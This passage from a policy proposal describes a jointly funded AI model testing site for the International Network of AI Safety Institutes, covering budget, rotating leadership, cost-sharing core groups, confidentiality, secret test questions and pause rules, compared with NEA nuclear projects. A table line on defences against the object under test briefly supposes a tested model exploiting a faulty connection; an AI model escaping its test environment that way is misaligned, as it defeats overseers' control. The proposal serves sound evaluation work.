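| Staff, security and updates at the site | 2.0 |
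| Grants for expensive tests | 1.5 |
| New secret questions | 0.6 |
| Reserve for upkeep | 0.5 |
| Secretariat | 0.4 |

A different institute leads the testing each year. When a developer offers a model, the lead institute can begin light tests within days, without a vote. This follows the advice of the French institute, INESIA, as summarised by UK AISI, that testers with limited resources should first identify the decision a test will inform, then use light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

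If the cheap tests raise concerns, two or more institutes can form a core group. They pay half the cost of a deeper test, and a grant from the fund covers the rest. The other members receive the results but have less say in the test's design. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses joint funding, a secretariat and a tiered structure for the Network, which would all fit this arrangement.

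Members keep results confidential for 60 days, so that the developer can fix dangerous faults before others learn how to exploit them. The questions stay secret while they are in use. Once leading models solve nearly all of them, members publish the harmless ones so that outsiders can check the earlier scores.

The reserve is meant to keep the site and its crew in place between tests. After four years it would hold €2 million, enough to run the site for a year without other income. This reserve is 10 per cent of the budget, while the emergency reserve in FIDES-II is about 1.2 per cent of its second-term budget.

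In the illustration, any member can stop a test that looks unsafe, and work can resume once an outside inspector and two thirds of the members agree. The FIDES-II agreement also provides for suspending work to protect people's health, safety or security, but new conditions for resuming it need unanimous approval. Under that rule, one institute could keep the AI site closed while developers released several new models.

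| Feature | Precedent in NEA projects |
|---|---|
| Small common fund, with a host that provides the site | Yes |
| Core groups that pay extra for expensive tests | Yes, in FIDES-II |
| Temporary confidentiality | Yes, but usually for years |
| Reserve for upkeep | Partial, since FIDES-II has a small emergency reserve |
| Rotating lead institute | Partial, since operating agents differ between projects but are tied to their own facilities |
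| Secret questions | Partial, since blind tests hide the measurements until analysts have submitted their predictions |
| Testing a new model without a board vote | None |
| Defences against the object under test | None, since fuel can leak but cannot exploit a faulty connection |

An equal share of the fund would be €500,000 a year, a noticeable expense for smaller members. Canada's C$50 million for AI safety works out at C$10 million a year. That money also supports the country's own research on subjects such as cybersecurity, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). Members could set lower fees for small institutes, but the larger ones might then expect more influence over the tests.

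This design would not force a developer to send its model. Before building the site, members could ask developers to commit in writing to a few tests. If none agreed, the institutes could still use the site for hazardous tests on open-weight models, but a much smaller one would probably be enough.
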